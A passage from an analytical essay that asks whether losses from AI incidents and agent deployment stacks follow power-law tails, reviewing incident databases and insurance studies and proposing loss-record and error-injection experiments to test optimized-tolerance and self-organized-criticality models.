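- The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, as *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains. These are ranks, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, and one cannot fit a power law to them.
- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines self-driving incidents, of which 96% rate as negligible or minor. Only three rate as substantial, far too few to estimate a tail.
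- *RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 incidents and finds a heavy tail in the number of reports per incident. Its exponent of 2.53 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.5 if, as is usual, it refers to the density. But this measures press attention.

Public databases also miss many incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they contain only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered, while developers can collect much fuller records of their own systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the public counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound doesn't help estimate the exponent, because news outlets probably miss small incidents more often than large ones, which would make the tail look heavier.

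Insurers have a direct interest in loss sizes, but they also lack the data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its range of losses from cyberattacks and software failures, and explicitly does not estimate claim rates for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to estimate severity from simulated deployments and red teaming, where testers try to make a system fail. These methods could show how bad a known kind of failure can get, but testers may overlook the same rare failures that the designers did.

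### Data and experiments that would decide

A useful loss record would give, for each incident, the loss in money or hours, the amount at stake, the kind of disturbance that started it, and how much protection the stack had against that kind. Operators would have to define the categories in advance and include incidents that reviewers stopped early. By Clauset and colleagues' standard, locating where a power law begins would take about 1,000 losses in the tail. Few companies will have that many, so they would have to pool their records. They would also have to keep each stack identifiable, because mixing different systems can hide the pattern in each.

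Experiments could give an answer sooner, because engineers can copy a stack but not a forest or a power grid. To test for HOT, they could replay real tasks in a copy with simulated payments and customers. They would change the mix of incidents while keeping their number fixed, then compare the losses before anyone reassigns protection. In a separate test, they should distribute the same review hours and filters at random across the stack. If losses rise sharply in both tests, the protection was fitted to the old mix.

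Applying HOT to AI deployment stacks would also require showing that protection is scarce. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They injected errors into six arrangements of agents, measured how each agent passed them on, and used the results to decide where to add retrieved evidence. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and the amount of text processed rose by 16%. If well-placed protection usually takes this little extra processing, designers have not reached the optimum that HOT assumes, and large losses would result more from neglect than from a trade-off.

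A test for SOC has to measure the branching ratio, the average number of further errors each error directly causes. Engineers could inject errors one at a time into a copy of the stack and count the errors each one directly causes. If these counts vary about as much as random arrivals do, about 800 injected errors would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a ratio of 0.9 from 1. Engineers could then simulate years of operation, in which the workload grows and staff repair whatever fails, starting one copy with a large margin and another with a small margin. SOC predicts that both copies will approach a ratio of 1. If the ratio settles well below 1, or depends on where the copy started, the stack is not self-organizing to a critical point, even if its losses have a heavy tail.
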